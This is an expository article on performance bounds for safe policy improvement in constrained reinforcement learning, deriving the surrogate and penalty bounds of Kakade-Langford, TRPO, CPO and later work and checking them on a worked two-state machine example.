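# Performance bounds for safe policy improvement: what can be guaranteed about reward and cost after a constrained update

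## What a policy update changes in expected reward and cost

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The system's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. In each round of training, the system collects data by acting under its current policy, then an algorithm uses the data to replace that policy with a slightly different one. Performance bounds for policy improvement are theorems that give a lower bound on how much one such replacement changes expected reward and, where some outcomes carry a cost, an upper bound on how much it changes expected cost. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved an early bound of this kind in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Later work extended it to neural networks, to problems with safety limits and, most recently, to language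 models.

The bounds matter because someone often has to accept or reject the new policy before it has run. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product. Some behaviours could damage the arm or the plant around it, or harm people working nearby. A trial run would show how good the new policy is, but it could also cause that harm. The engineer instead has a record of how the old policy behaved.

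One line of research, called *safe policy improvement*, treats the choice between the old policy and a new one as a statistical test. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the task as using only data from the old policy to find one that beats it with high probability, up to a loss the user will accept. The algorithm in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) returns a new policy only if a lower confidence limit on its gain over the baseline is above zero. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the same rule to cost, so the new policy is used only if an upper confidence limit on its expected cost is below a threshold. All of these methods have to use data from one policy to draw conclusions about another. This is difficult even with unlimited data, which the rest of this section assumes.

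### Rewards, costs and limits

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a distribution over starting states. The *return* of a policy π is its expected discounted sum of rewards,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes each later step count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter and goes by the name of *effective horizon*. At γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, at γ = 0.99 it is 100.

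A *constrained* Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs. Each step produces a cost c as well as a reward, and the *cost return* J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of the costs. A policy is feasible if J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is a set limit, and the problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest return. If there are several costs, each has its own limit, and a feasible policy meets them all. Both J and J_C are averages over runs, so a feasible policy can still produce single runs whose cost is far above d.

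The running example is a machine that is either working (state S) or failed (state F). In S, the available actions are "careful", which earns 1 and keeps the machine in S, and "fast", which earns 2 but leads to F with probability 0.5. In F, the only action earns 0, incurs a cost of 1 and returns the machine to S. The machine starts in S, and γ = 0.9. The old policy π picks "fast" with probability 0.1, and the proposed policy π' picks it with probability 0.2.

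With so few states both returns have a closed form. Write p for the probability of "fast". The value of S is the immediate reward 1 + p plus 0.9 times the value of the next state, and the value of F is 0.9 times the value of S. Solving the two equations gives

J = (1 + p) / (0.1 + 0.045p) and J_C = 0.45p / (0.1 + 0.045p).

The update therefore raises the return by 0.483, from 10.526 to 11.009, and the cost return by 0.395, from 0.431 to 0.826. If the cost limit is between 0.431 and 0.826, the old policy satisfies it and the new one violates it. The formulas used to calculate these returns are available only for toy problems.

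Papers scale these quantities differently. Kakade and Langford multiply every return by 1−γ so that it lies between zero and the largest single reward. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) also multiplies returns by 1−γ. On that scale, the example's return rises from 1.053 to 1.101. The other figures here are unscaled.

### A guarantee for each update and a guarantee at convergence

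Kakade and Langford ask three questions about any method that improves policies step by step: whether some measure of performance improves at every step, how hard it is to verify that a particular update improves this measure, and what level of performance the method reaches after a reasonable number of updates. A performance bound applies to a single update, whereas much of the work on constrained reinforcement learning proves results about where a long sequence of updates ends up.

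The difference is clearest in primal-dual methods, which penalize cost with a penalty weight that rises while the cost return is above the limit and falls while it is below. Achiam and colleagues point out that the intermediate policies carry no guarantee, since only the policy at convergence has to meet the limit. Milosevic and colleagues call the requirement that the constraints hold throughout training *safe exploration*, and the requirement that only the final policy meet them *safe convergence*. Safe convergence is enough for a robot that learns in a simulator, but a robot that learns on a factory floor needs safe exploration.

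Convergence guarantees vary in strength. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, note that primal-dual updates can oscillate, so the last policy may be infeasible even when the averages over training are good. For example, if the limit is 0.8 and the policies alternate between cost returns of 0.4 and 1.2, the average meets the limit but every second policy exceeds it by half. This matters because the user deploys a single policy. Tran and colleagues add regularising terms that damp the oscillation, and prove a result about the last policy. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that where the limit binds at the optimum, and given exact gradients and some regularity conditions, the gap between cost return and limit shrinks to zero. The cost return can approach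 the limit from either side, and if it approaches from above, the policies exceed the limit during training.

Deciding whether to accept or reject an update requires a guarantee for that update. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) uses "anytime" to describe an algorithm whose constraints hold at every iteration, with the caveat that a finite number of episodes can support this claim only in probability. Per-update guarantees do not ensure continued progress, since a sequence of updates can stall far below the best achievable return even if none of them makes the policy worse.

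### How far apart two policies are

A bound on the effect of an update needs a measure of the update's size, and the literature uses two. The *total variation* (TV) distance in a state s is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities:

TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π'(a|s) − π(a|s)|.

In state S of the example, the TV distance between the two policies is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, and in F, where there is no choice of action, it is 0. Suppose both policies choose their action using the same random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The old policy goes fast if the number is below 0.1, and the new one goes fast if it is below 0.2. They then disagree only when the number falls between 0.1 and 0.2, which happens one time in ten. In general, two policies at TV distance α can share their randomness so that they pick the same action with probability 1−α. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman,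 Levine and colleagues, 2015) bases one of its proofs on this fact.

The other measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(s) = Σₐ π'(a|s) ln[ π'(a|s) / π(a|s) ].

In S, the KL divergence with the new policy first is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.044. Unlike TV, KL divergence depends on the order of the policies, and with the old policy first it is 0.037. Achiam and colleagues put the new policy first, while Schulman and colleagues put the old one first.

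*Pinsker's inequality* connects the two measures: TV ≤ √(KL/2). In state S the right-hand side is 0.149, against a true TV of 0.1, and with the old policy first it is 0.135. Since TV is symmetric, the inequality holds in either order. It is useful because the proofs produce TV, while the algorithms that practitioners run put their limit on KL. Those algorithms also limit an average over states instead of the value in each one. Achiam and colleagues close that gap with Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average:

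average TV ≤ √(½ · average KL).

Over the states that the old policy visits in the example, this inequality gives 0.096 ≤ 0.146. Converting to KL form keeps the bound valid but makes it looser, since the left side is about a third smaller than the right. Every bound in KL form is looser for the same reason.

### The performance difference identity

The central fact is an exact formula for J(π') − J(π). Stating it takes a few more quantities, all of them about the old policy. Let V(s) be the return that π collects when it starts from s. Let Q(s,a) be the return from taking action a in s once and following π afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference,

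A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

or how much better the action a is than the old policy's average behaviour in that state. If the old policy chooses the actions, the advantages average to zero in every state. If the new policy chooses them, they average to

Ā(s) = Σₐ π'(a|s) A(s,a),

the expected advantage of the new policy in s. The cost versions, A_C and Āc, have the same definitions with costs in place of rewards, so a positive value there is bad news.

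Finally, the *state distribution* ρ(s) of the old policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in s:

ρ(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π).

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to one. Write ρ' for the same quantity under π'. The *performance difference identity*, which Kakade and Langford state as a lemma, is then

J(π') − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ'(s) Ā(s).

The change in return is the effective horizon times the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there.

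The proof is short, and Schulman and colleagues give it in roughly the following form. By the definition of Q, the advantage of an action is the expected value of r + γV(s') − V(s), where s' is the next state. Let the *new* policy generate a run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … and add up these terms with their discounts:

[r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γV(s₃) − V(s₂)] + …

The +γV(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γV(s₁) in the next, +γ²V(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, the final leftover term shrinks to zero, leaving the discounted sum of rewards minus V(s₀). Over runs of the new policy, the discounted rewards average to J(π'), and V(s₀) averages to J(π) because both policies start from the same distribution of states. The expected sum of discounted advantages along the new policy's runs is therefore exactly J(π') − J(π). Grouping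 the terms by state gives the form above, since the total discounted weight on s is ρ'(s)/(1−γ) and the average advantage there is Ā(s).

The argument does not require π' to be close to π. It also does not depend on what r represents, so replacing rewards with costs gives the corresponding identity for J_C(π') − J_C(π). Rescaling by 1−γ preserves the identity because it multiplies both sides by the same factor. Achiam and colleagues observe that the cancellation works for any function of the state, not only V, and they prove their bounds for any such function.

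The return therefore cannot fall if Ā(s) is zero or more in every state, whatever ρ' is. Classical policy iteration improves a policy this way, by choosing the action with the greatest advantage in every state. Schulman and colleagues consider it typically unavoidable that Ā(s) is negative in some states when the advantages are estimated and the policy is a neural network that cannot set each state's action probabilities separately. The sign of the sum then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

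### Why the identity cannot be evaluated in advance

ρ' is the only term in the formula that we can't observe or estimate from the old policy's data or look up, because it is the share of time the new policy spends in each state. Observing it requires running the new policy. We can estimate A(s,a) from the old policy's data, and we already know π'(a|s). Russo (2026) similarly notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that estimating an improvement directly requires fresh runs of the new policy and fresh labels for their outcomes.

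Reweighting the old runs can estimate the new policy's reward and cost, but the weights can become very large. Each run's weight is its probability under π' divided by its probability under π, which is a product of one factor per decision. In the example, "fast" contributes a factor of 2 and "careful" a factor of 0.89, so a run of ten "fast" choices has a weight of 1,024, and such runs are rare in the data, if they occur at all. Kakade and Langford give an extreme example, a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and a reweighting scheme that reached it sooner would need exponentially large weights.

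### The surrogate

The usual answer is to leave the states as they are and correct only the actions. Replace ρ' by ρ in the identity, and the result is the *surrogate*:

1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ(s) Ā(s).

We can estimate this formula's value from old data by using the states as the old policy visited them and weighting each recorded action by the single ratio π'(a|s)/π(a|s), instead of by a long product of ratios. Kakade and Langford call the average in the formula, without the factor in front, the *policy advantage*. Milosevic and colleagues use the term for both reward and cost.

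The error of the surrogate is the difference between the two sums,

1/(1−γ) · Σₛ [ρ'(s) − ρ(s)] Ā(s).

Russo writes the new policy's performance as the old performance plus the surrogate plus this remainder, and attributes the remainder to distribution shift. Each term in the remainder is the product of ρ' − ρ and Ā. Both factors are zero when the policies coincide, because the state distributions are then the same and the old policy's own advantages average to zero. For a small change of size α, each factor is of order α, so their product is of order α², while the surrogate is of order α. The surrogate and the true change therefore have the same value and slope at π' = π, which is what "agree to first order" means.

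Schulman and colleagues explain their proof using shared randomness, which gives another view of the same fact. The two policies stay in the same state until they first pick different actions, so the surrogate accounts correctly for that first disagreement. It goes wrong only for later disagreements, in states that the first one led to. An error therefore requires at least two disagreements, and their joint probability is of order α².

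Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still start from this first-order agreement when they adapt the theory to language models in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The agreement guarantees that a sufficiently small step that improves the surrogate also improves the return, but, as Schulman and colleagues remark, it does not specify how small the step must be.

### The example in numbers

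Under the old policy, V(S) = 10.526 and V(F) = 0.9 × 10.526 = 9.474. "Fast" gives a reward of 2 and then leads to S or F with equal chance, so its Q-value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.000 and its advantage is 0.474. "Careful" has a Q-value of 1 + 0.9 × 10.526 = 10.474 and an advantage of −0.053. The cost advantages are calculated the same way, with costs in place of rewards.

| State and action | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Old probability | New probability |
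|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, careful | −0.0526 | −0.0431 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| S, fast | 0.4737 | 0.3876 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| F, only action | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The expected advantage in S under the new probabilities is 0.8 × (−0.0526) + 0.2 × 0.4737 = 0.0526 for reward. The same weighting gives 0.0431 for cost. Both are zero in F, so only the state share of S matters. That share is 1/(1 + 0.45p), which falls from 0.957 under the old policy to 0.917 under the new one because a machine that goes fast more often spends more of its time in repair.

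With the new share, the identity gives 10 × 0.9174 × 0.0526 = 0.483 for reward and 10 × 0.9174 × 0.0431 = 0.395 for cost, matching the closed forms. The surrogate uses the old share, 0.9569, and gives 0.504 for reward and 0.412 for cost, both about 4% too high. One smaller update and some larger ones from the same old policy show how the error grows.

| New probability of "fast" | Change in return | Surrogate | Change in cost return | Surrogate for cost |
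|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.0501 | 0.0504 | 0.0410 | 0.0412 |
| 0.2 | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.395 | 0.412 |
| 0.5 | 1.719 | 2.015 | 1.406 | 1.648 |
| 1.0 | 3.267 | 4.533 | 2.673 | 3.709 |

Between the top two rows, the step grows tenfold and the error in the return grows about a hundredfold, from 0.0002 to 0.021, as expected from the first-order argument. If the machine always goes fast, the surrogate overestimates both changes by nearly 40%.

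The surrogate's overestimate of cost errs on the side of caution, but only because of how this machine is set up. Suppose the machine has a second option in F, "wait", which earns 0, costs 1 and stays in F. The old policy never waits. The new one goes fast with probability 0.2, as before, and waits half the time in F. We assume the advantages are known exactly, since the old policy provides no data on waiting. The expected advantage of the new policy in F is now −0.474 for reward and +0.431 for cost, but the surrogate gives these figures little weight because the old policy spends only 4.3% of its discounted time in F. It predicts that return will rise by 0.300 and cost return by 0.598. The new policy actually spends 14.1% of its discounted time in F, and its return falls by 0.214 while its cost return rises by 0.976.

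This update is only slightly larger than the original one when measured over the old policy's states, with an average TV distance of 0.117 instead of 0.096. Yet the surrogate gives the wrong sign for the change in reward and misses almost 40% of the added cost. To certify an update in advance, we have to subtract from the surrogate a penalty that covers the worst shift in states that a policy change of that size can cause.

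## A lower bound on reward after an update

The surrogate is wrong only because the new policy spends its time in different states, so a lower bound on reward requires an upper bound on the error this shift can cause. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) derives an upper bound that depends on the average size of the policy change, and Achiam and colleagues based *Constrained Policy Optimization* on it a year later. The proof multiplies two worst-case values, and the machine from the running example shows how much each one loosens the bound.

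### Deriving the bound

The surrogate's error is 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ [ρ'(s) − ρ(s)] Ā(s). Let ε be the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy in any state:

ε = maxₛ |Ā(s)|.

No term of the sum can then be larger than ε times the change in that state's share, which gives

|error| ≤ ε/(1−γ) · Σₛ |ρ'(s) − ρ(s)|.

The maximum covers every state, including those the old policy never visits, because the new policy may visit them. In the example, raising the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.2 moves a share of 0.0395 from S to F, so the absolute changes add up to 0.079. With ε = 0.0526, the right-hand side is 0.042, twice the true error of 0.021. It is larger because the inequality allows for Ā being +ε in every state that loses share and −ε in every state that gains it, but in the machine Ā is zero in F.

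The state distribution of the new policy is still unknown, so the next step bounds the shift itself. Let μ be the distribution of starting states, and let P and P' be the state-to-state transition probabilities under the two policies. A state gets its discounted share from runs that start there and from moves into it one step later:

ρ = (1−γ)μ + γPρ and ρ' = (1−γ)μ + γP'ρ'.

Subtracting one equation from the other and regrouping gives

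ρ' − ρ = γP'(ρ' − ρ) + γ(P' − P)ρ.

On the right, the first term is the existing gap carried forward by one step. The second is the fresh gap that the changed action probabilities open up in states the old policy visits. Carrying a gap forward through P' cannot increase the sum of its absolute values, and the fresh gap from a state s is at most the total change in action probabilities there, which is 2·TV(s). If D is the sum of the absolute differences between ρ' and ρ, then D ≤ γD + 2γ · (average TV), and therefore

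Σₛ |ρ'(s) − ρ(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ(s) TV(s).

Achiam believed this inequality was new. It is useful because the average on the right is over the old policy's states, so it can be estimated from the old data. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) proves the same inequality in nearly the same way.

This inequality also loses most of the precision. In the example, its right-hand side is 1.72, while the true value is 0.079. The sum can never exceed 2, so the inequality allows almost any shift. A factor of 2 comes from the fact that "fast" breaks the machine only half the time, so half of the changed actions lead to the same next state as before. The remaining factor of 11 arises because the proof adds up gaps over the whole effective horizon, as if one failure changed the machine's state permanently, when the machine actually returns to S after one step.

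Putting the two inequalities together gives Corollary 1 of Achiam and colleagues:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · Σₛ ρ(s) [ Ā(s) − (2γε/(1−γ)) · TV(s) ].

The first part of the bound is the surrogate, and the second is the *penalty term*, which is 2γε/(1−γ)² times the average TV distance. For the machine, the penalty is 180 × 0.0526 × 0.0957 = 0.907, about 44 times the surrogate's actual error. The surrogate is 0.504, so the lower bound on the change in return is −0.403. The return actually rises by 0.483, but we cannot certify this improvement with Corollary 1.

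In the variant where the machine can also wait in F, the surrogate wrongly predicts a gain of 0.300. The average TV distance is only a fifth larger than before, but ε is nine times larger because the new policy's worst expected advantage, −0.474, is in F. The penalty rises to 10.0, so the bound allows a loss of up to 9.7, and a user who accepts only certified updates would reject this one. Since the old policy is rarely in F, averaging ε over the states that policy visits would have hidden the problem.

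The corollary follows from a more general result, Theorem 1 of Achiam and colleagues, which allows any function f of the state in place of V and replaces the advantage with r + γf(s') − f(s). The penalty depends on f. If f is the value function of the *new* policy, ε is zero and the bound becomes an equality, but finding that function requires evaluating the new policy, which the bound was meant to avoid. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the change, with the penalty added instead of subtracted. Achiam and colleagues call the bounds tight in the weak sense that all the expressions are zero when π' = π, which leaves open how loose the bounds are for any actual change.

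### Conservative policy iteration

The oldest bound in this family is tight in a much stronger sense, though only for one kind of update. Kakade and Langford considered policies that mix the old policy with a *target policy* π̂, usually one that is greedy, meaning that it picks actions with large advantages:

π'(a|s) = (1−α) π(a|s) + α π̂(a|s).

Write A, without arguments, for the policy advantage of the target, and ε̂ for the target's largest absolute expected advantage in any state. Their theorem is

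J(π') − J(π) ≥ α/(1−γ) · [ A − 2αγε̂ / (1−γ(1−α)) ].

In the proof, each action is drawn from the target policy with probability α and from the old policy otherwise. With probability (1−α)ᵗ, every action before time t came from the old policy, and the state at time t then has the same distribution as under the old policy. In all other cases the state could be anything, and the target's expected advantage can differ from its average over the old policy's states by at most 2ε̂. The new policy follows the target a fraction α of the time, so the shortfall at time t is at most 2αε̂[1 − (1−α)ᵗ]. The penalty is the discounted sum of these bounds.

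Kakade and Langford remark, without giving an example, that there is a two-state problem in which this bound is exact for every α. In one such problem, the old policy stays in state 1 and earns 0. Leaving earns 1 and leads permanently to state 2, where the old policy's action earns 0 and the alternative earns −1. The target policy leaves state 1 and then always takes the alternative. Its expected advantage is +1 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, and since the old policy never leaves state 1, A = ε̂ = 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.2, the surrogate predicts a gain of 2, while the actual change and the theorem's lower bound are both −0.571. Any smaller penalty that depends only on A, ε̂, α and γ would therefore be invalid for some mixtures, so the horizon factor cannot be reduced without further information about the problem.

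To get a step size from the theorem, Kakade and Langford replace ε̂ with the largest possible reward R and simplify the denominator to 1−γ. The bound is then a quadratic in α, with its maximum at

α = (1−γ)A / (4R), and a guaranteed gain of A² / (8R).

Both formulas use returns multiplied by 1−γ. With R = 1, A = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the step α is 0.00025, so the target policy makes one decision in 4,000. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1, so crossing the whole range would take 800 such updates if A stayed at 0.1. On the unscaled returns used elsewhere here, the same advantage is 10 and the gain is 0.125 out of a possible 100. Putting the unscaled 10 into the formula for α gives a step 100 times too large. Metelli and colleagues give the unscaled formula for α, which has (1−γ)² in place of 1−γ.

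On the machine, with "always fast" as the target, the formula raises the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.1005 and guarantees an unscaled gain of 0.0013. The theorem, with the true ε̂, guarantees a gain of up to 0.081. Nearly all of the difference comes from using R = 2 for a quantity that is 0.047 on the rescaled returns.

The full algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, repeats such updates until it no longer finds a target with a large enough advantage. If τ is the accuracy of the procedure that finds the targets, the algorithm calls that procedure at most 72R²/τ² times, which is 7,200 for R = 1 and τ = 0.1. With high probability, every update improves the return from a restart distribution that the user chooses. Kakade and Langford recommend spreading this distribution widely over the states. The return from the problem's own starting states is not guaranteed to rise at each update.

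*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares conservative policy iteration with approximate policy iteration, which switches fully to the greedy policy at each step. Conservative policy iteration can have an arbitrarily better guarantee for the final policy, but its number of iterations grows like 1/τ² instead of log(1/τ). It must also store every target policy it has mixed in. Scherrer considers the theoretical step size too conservative in practice and advises a line search or a small fixed α.

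### From mixtures to any two policies

A neural network cannot easily represent a growing mixture of its earlier versions, and Schulman and colleagues call the class of mixtures unwieldy and restrictive. Their theorem, which underlies the algorithm Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), applies to any pair of policies. With α now standing for the largest TV distance in any state, the penalty is

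4γ · max|A(s,a)| · α² / (1−γ)².

They give one proof based on shared randomness, which takes the place of the coin toss, and another based on matrix perturbation.

Bounds with a squared distance have a constant of 2 in some papers and 4 in others. Both constants follow from Corollary 1, but with different measures of the advantage. The old policy's advantages average to zero, so Ā(s) is the sum over actions of [π'(a|s) − π(a|s)] A(s,a), which is at most 2·TV(s)·max|A|. Hence ε ≤ 2α · max|A|. Substituting this for ε, and α for the average TV distance, turns the 2 of Corollary 1 into a 4 and adds the second factor of α. For a mixture, the expected advantage of the new policy in each state is exactly α times the target's, so ε = αε̂. The same substitution then gives 2γε̂α²/(1−γ)², the form in which Schulman and colleagues quote the 2002 result. Since ε̂ is an average of advantages, it is never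 larger than max|A|. The constant 2 is therefore also valid with max|A| for mixtures, but this argument does not justify it for other updates.

Schulman and colleagues also state their theorem in terms of KL divergence, using TV² ≤ KL. Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound TV² ≤ KL/2, so their KL penalty could be half as large.

While Schulman and colleagues were generalising the kind of update, a group in Milan was tightening the penalty. Pirotta, Restelli and Calandriello published a bound in 2013 that used the largest policy change in any state, and the journal version by Metelli and colleagues replaces it with the average. They also have a smaller quantity than ε. Both state distributions add up to one, so subtracting the same constant from Ā in every state leaves the surrogate's error unchanged. The best constant is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values of Ā, and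 the largest absolute value that remains is half the range. Half the range is never more than ε. (Theorem 1 of Achiam and colleagues contains the same refinement, since adding a constant to f has the same effect.)

For the machine, Ā ranges from 0 to 0.0526, so the refinement halves the penalty, which is enough to change whether the bound guarantees an improvement. The table compares the bounds on the same update. Its last column gives the largest increase in the probability of "fast" that keeps the lower bound above zero.

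| Bound | Policy distance | Advantage | Penalty | Certified change in return | Largest certified step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakade and Langford, mixtures only | mixing weight, 0.111 | target's worst state, 0.474 | 0.526 | −0.023 | 0.092 |
| Schulman and colleagues, TV form | largest TV, 0.100 | largest single advantage, 0.474 | 1.705 | −1.202 | 0.030 |
| Achiam and colleagues, Corollary 1 | average TV, 0.096 | new policy's worst state, 0.053 | 0.907 | −0.403 | 0.056 |
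| Achiam and colleagues, KL form | √(½ · average KL), 0.146 | new policy's worst state, 0.053 | 1.381 | −0.877 | 0.034 |
| Metelli and colleagues | average TV, 0.096 | half the range, 0.026 | 0.453 | +0.050 | 0.111 |

Only the bound of Metelli and colleagues guarantees an improvement from this update, of about a tenth of the real gain. Kakade and Langford's 2002 bound, the oldest, comes second. Achiam and colleagues present their result as a tightening of earlier bounds, including that one, but the 2002 penalty is smaller on this update. This is because it keeps the factor 1−γ(1−α), which is 0.2 here, where the later proofs have 1−γ = 0.1. The later bounds are more general, and they use an average that can be estimated from data.

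### Why maximising the bound cannot make the policy worse

So far the bound has been a test for an update that someone else proposes. It can also choose the update. Define

M(π') = J(π) + surrogate − penalty.

This function is never above the true return J(π'), and it equals J(π) at π' = π, where the surrogate and the penalty are both zero. If π' maximises M, then

J(π') ≥ M(π') ≥ M(π) = J(π).

The first inequality is the performance bound, and the second holds because the old policy was one of the candidates. Schulman and colleagues identify this procedure as a *minorisation-maximisation* algorithm, a class that includes the expectation-maximisation method from statistics. Each round builds a function that lies below the objective and touches it at the current point, then maximises that function.

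Any π' with M(π') ≥ M(π) is at least as good as the old policy, so the optimiser can stop before it reaches the maximum of M. The search can be limited to the policies that a particular neural network can represent, provided that the old policy is among them. The argument does assume exact advantages and a valid penalty for every candidate.

For the machine, let x be the increase in the probability of "fast". The surrogate is 5.04x. The penalty in Corollary 1 is 90.7x², which is quadratic because ε and the TV distance both grow in proportion to x. The surrogate minus the penalty is positive for x below 0.056 and largest at x = 0.028, where the certified gain is 0.070 and the true gain is 0.138. With the half-range penalty of Metelli and colleagues, the best step is twice as large, the certified gain is 0.140 and the true gain is 0.273.

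Metelli and colleagues use this kind of calculation to choose the mixing weight in their algorithm. The guaranteed gain is

A² / (2γ · distance · range),

where the distance is twice the average TV between the old and target policies and the range is that of the target's expected advantage. As the policy approaches the optimum, both quantities in the denominator tend to shrink, so the method can take larger steps than conservative policy iteration, whose denominator stays fixed. It also follows that the greedy policy is not always the best target. A policy with a slightly smaller advantage but much closer to the old one can have the larger guaranteed gain. Another version of their algorithm uses a separate mixing weight in each state and sets it to zero wherever the target has a negative expected advantage.

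### When the certified step is no step

The calculation for the machine used the true ε for every candidate policy. This is infeasible in a large problem because it requires finding the worst state for each candidate. Achiam therefore replaces ε with the constant max|A(s,a)|, which does not depend on the candidate, and describes this as a small additional bounding step. The resulting algorithm, Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration, maximises the surrogate minus a fixed multiple of the average TV distance. Achiam warns that a worst-case value for the constant could make the updates too conservative.

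For the machine, the constant is 0.474 and the penalty becomes 81.6x, while the surrogate is still 5.04x. The penalty is about 16 times the surrogate however small the step is, so the maximum is at x = 0 and the certified update leaves the policy unchanged.

The same thing happens outside this example. The surrogate is at most 2·max|A|/(1−γ) times the average TV distance, by the same inequality that produced the constant 4. The penalty with the constant in place of ε is γ/(1−γ) times that bound. When the discount factor is above one half, γ/(1−γ) exceeds 1, so the penalty is larger than the surrogate for every policy that differs from the old one in the states it visits. The algorithm's guarantee of non-decreasing returns is correct, but with exact quantities the algorithm meets it by leaving the policy unchanged. Choosing a different function f does not help, because both inequalities hold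 for any f.

The problem is how the penalty scales with the policy change. Near the old policy, the surrogate is proportional to the size of the change, so a penalty proportional to the *square* of the change is smaller than the surrogate for small enough steps. The penalty in Corollary 1 scales this way only if ε shrinks along with the policy change. Fixing ε makes the penalty proportional to the change itself. The theorem of Schulman and colleagues also uses max|A| but keeps the square, so it certifies steps of up to 0.030 for the machine, with a best gain of 0.037. However, its distance is a maximum over all states, which sampled data cannot establish.

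A user who wants a penalty with a constant coefficient and an average divergence can first restrict the candidate policies. If every candidate is within α of the old policy in every state, then ε is at most 2α · max|A| for all of them, and the penalty regains a second small factor, α. This restriction must also hold in unvisited states, which is still difficult to ensure.

Schulman and colleagues report that, even with the square, the penalty coefficient from their theorem would lead to very small steps in practice, and they replaced the penalty with a limit on the average KL divergence.

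### Guaranteed improvement and limited harm

With a limit in place of a penalty, the update picks the policy with the largest surrogate from a trust region, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the old one is at most δ. The minorise-maximise argument no longer applies, because nothing is subtracted from the surrogate. Proposition 1 of Achiam and colleagues gives what remains:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ −√(2δ) · γε / (1−γ)².

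The old policy is in the trust region and has a surrogate value of zero, so the best surrogate value in the region is at least zero. The penalty in KL form is at most 2γε/(1−γ)² · √(δ/2), which simplifies to the expression above.

The right-hand side is negative for every positive δ unless ε is zero. The proposition therefore limits the loss from one update but doesn't guarantee a gain, however small the trust region. The phrase "monotonic improvement", often used for trust region methods, describes what the penalised update would guarantee and what practitioners usually observe with the constrained one.

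Suppose the machine's trust region is just large enough to allow the probability of "fast" to change from 0.1 to 0.2, so δ = 0.0425. The surrogate rises with this probability, so the update picks 0.2, at the edge of the region. Proposition 1 then limits the loss to 1.381, or 13% of the old return, while the return actually rises by 0.483. This guarantee is usable for an engineer who can tolerate a 13% drop, and may be all they need, but it gives no reason to expect the next policy to be better than the current one.

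The proposition's bound is looser than necessary for a particular update, because it counts the surrogate as zero even though the optimiser has just maximised it. Using the surrogate's computed value instead gives a bound of 0.504 − 1.381 = −0.877 for the machine, which is still negative. The bound becomes positive when δ is about 0.0056 or less, because the surrogate shrinks in proportion to √δ while the penalty, including its ε, shrinks in proportion to δ. A small enough trust region therefore guarantees a gain whenever some direction increases the surrogate. How small it must be depends on ε, but δ in Proposition 1 is chosen without regard to ε.

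### When the advantages are approximate

All of these results assume exact values of A(s,a), while in practice a neural network estimates them. Achiam shows how the error enters. Let c(s) be the largest error in the estimated advantages in state s. The bound survives with the estimates in place of the true values if we increase the factor in front of TV(s) from 2γε/(1−γ) to

2 · [ c(s) + γε/(1−γ) ].

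An estimation error of up to 0.05 in state S would add 0.096 to the machine's penalty of 0.907. Estimation error adds less to the penalty than the shift in states because it has one fewer factor of the effective horizon, and because it matters only in states where the policy changes, weighted by how often the old policy visits them. But ε in this formula is still the worst-state value of the true advantages, and training a network on the old policy's states does not guarantee anything about that value.

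*Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the policy update greedy and instead changes how the algorithm estimates values. Ordinary policy iteration improves at every step when it stores an exact value for each state and action. It loses this property even with linear function approximation, because some estimates are too high and others too low. The paper's method, Reliable Policy Iteration, uses only estimates that cannot be too high.

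The method uses a consistency condition to ensure that its estimate f(s,a) is a lower bound on the policy's true Q-values. For every state and action, f(s,a) must be no greater than the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of f at the next state and action. If this holds, repeatedly replacing f with the result of that calculation never lowers the values, and they converge to the true Q-values, so f must lie at or below them. In each round, the method considers estimates that meet this condition and are nowhere lower than the previous one, and chooses the one furthest from the previous estimate. It then switches to the greedy policy for the new estimate.

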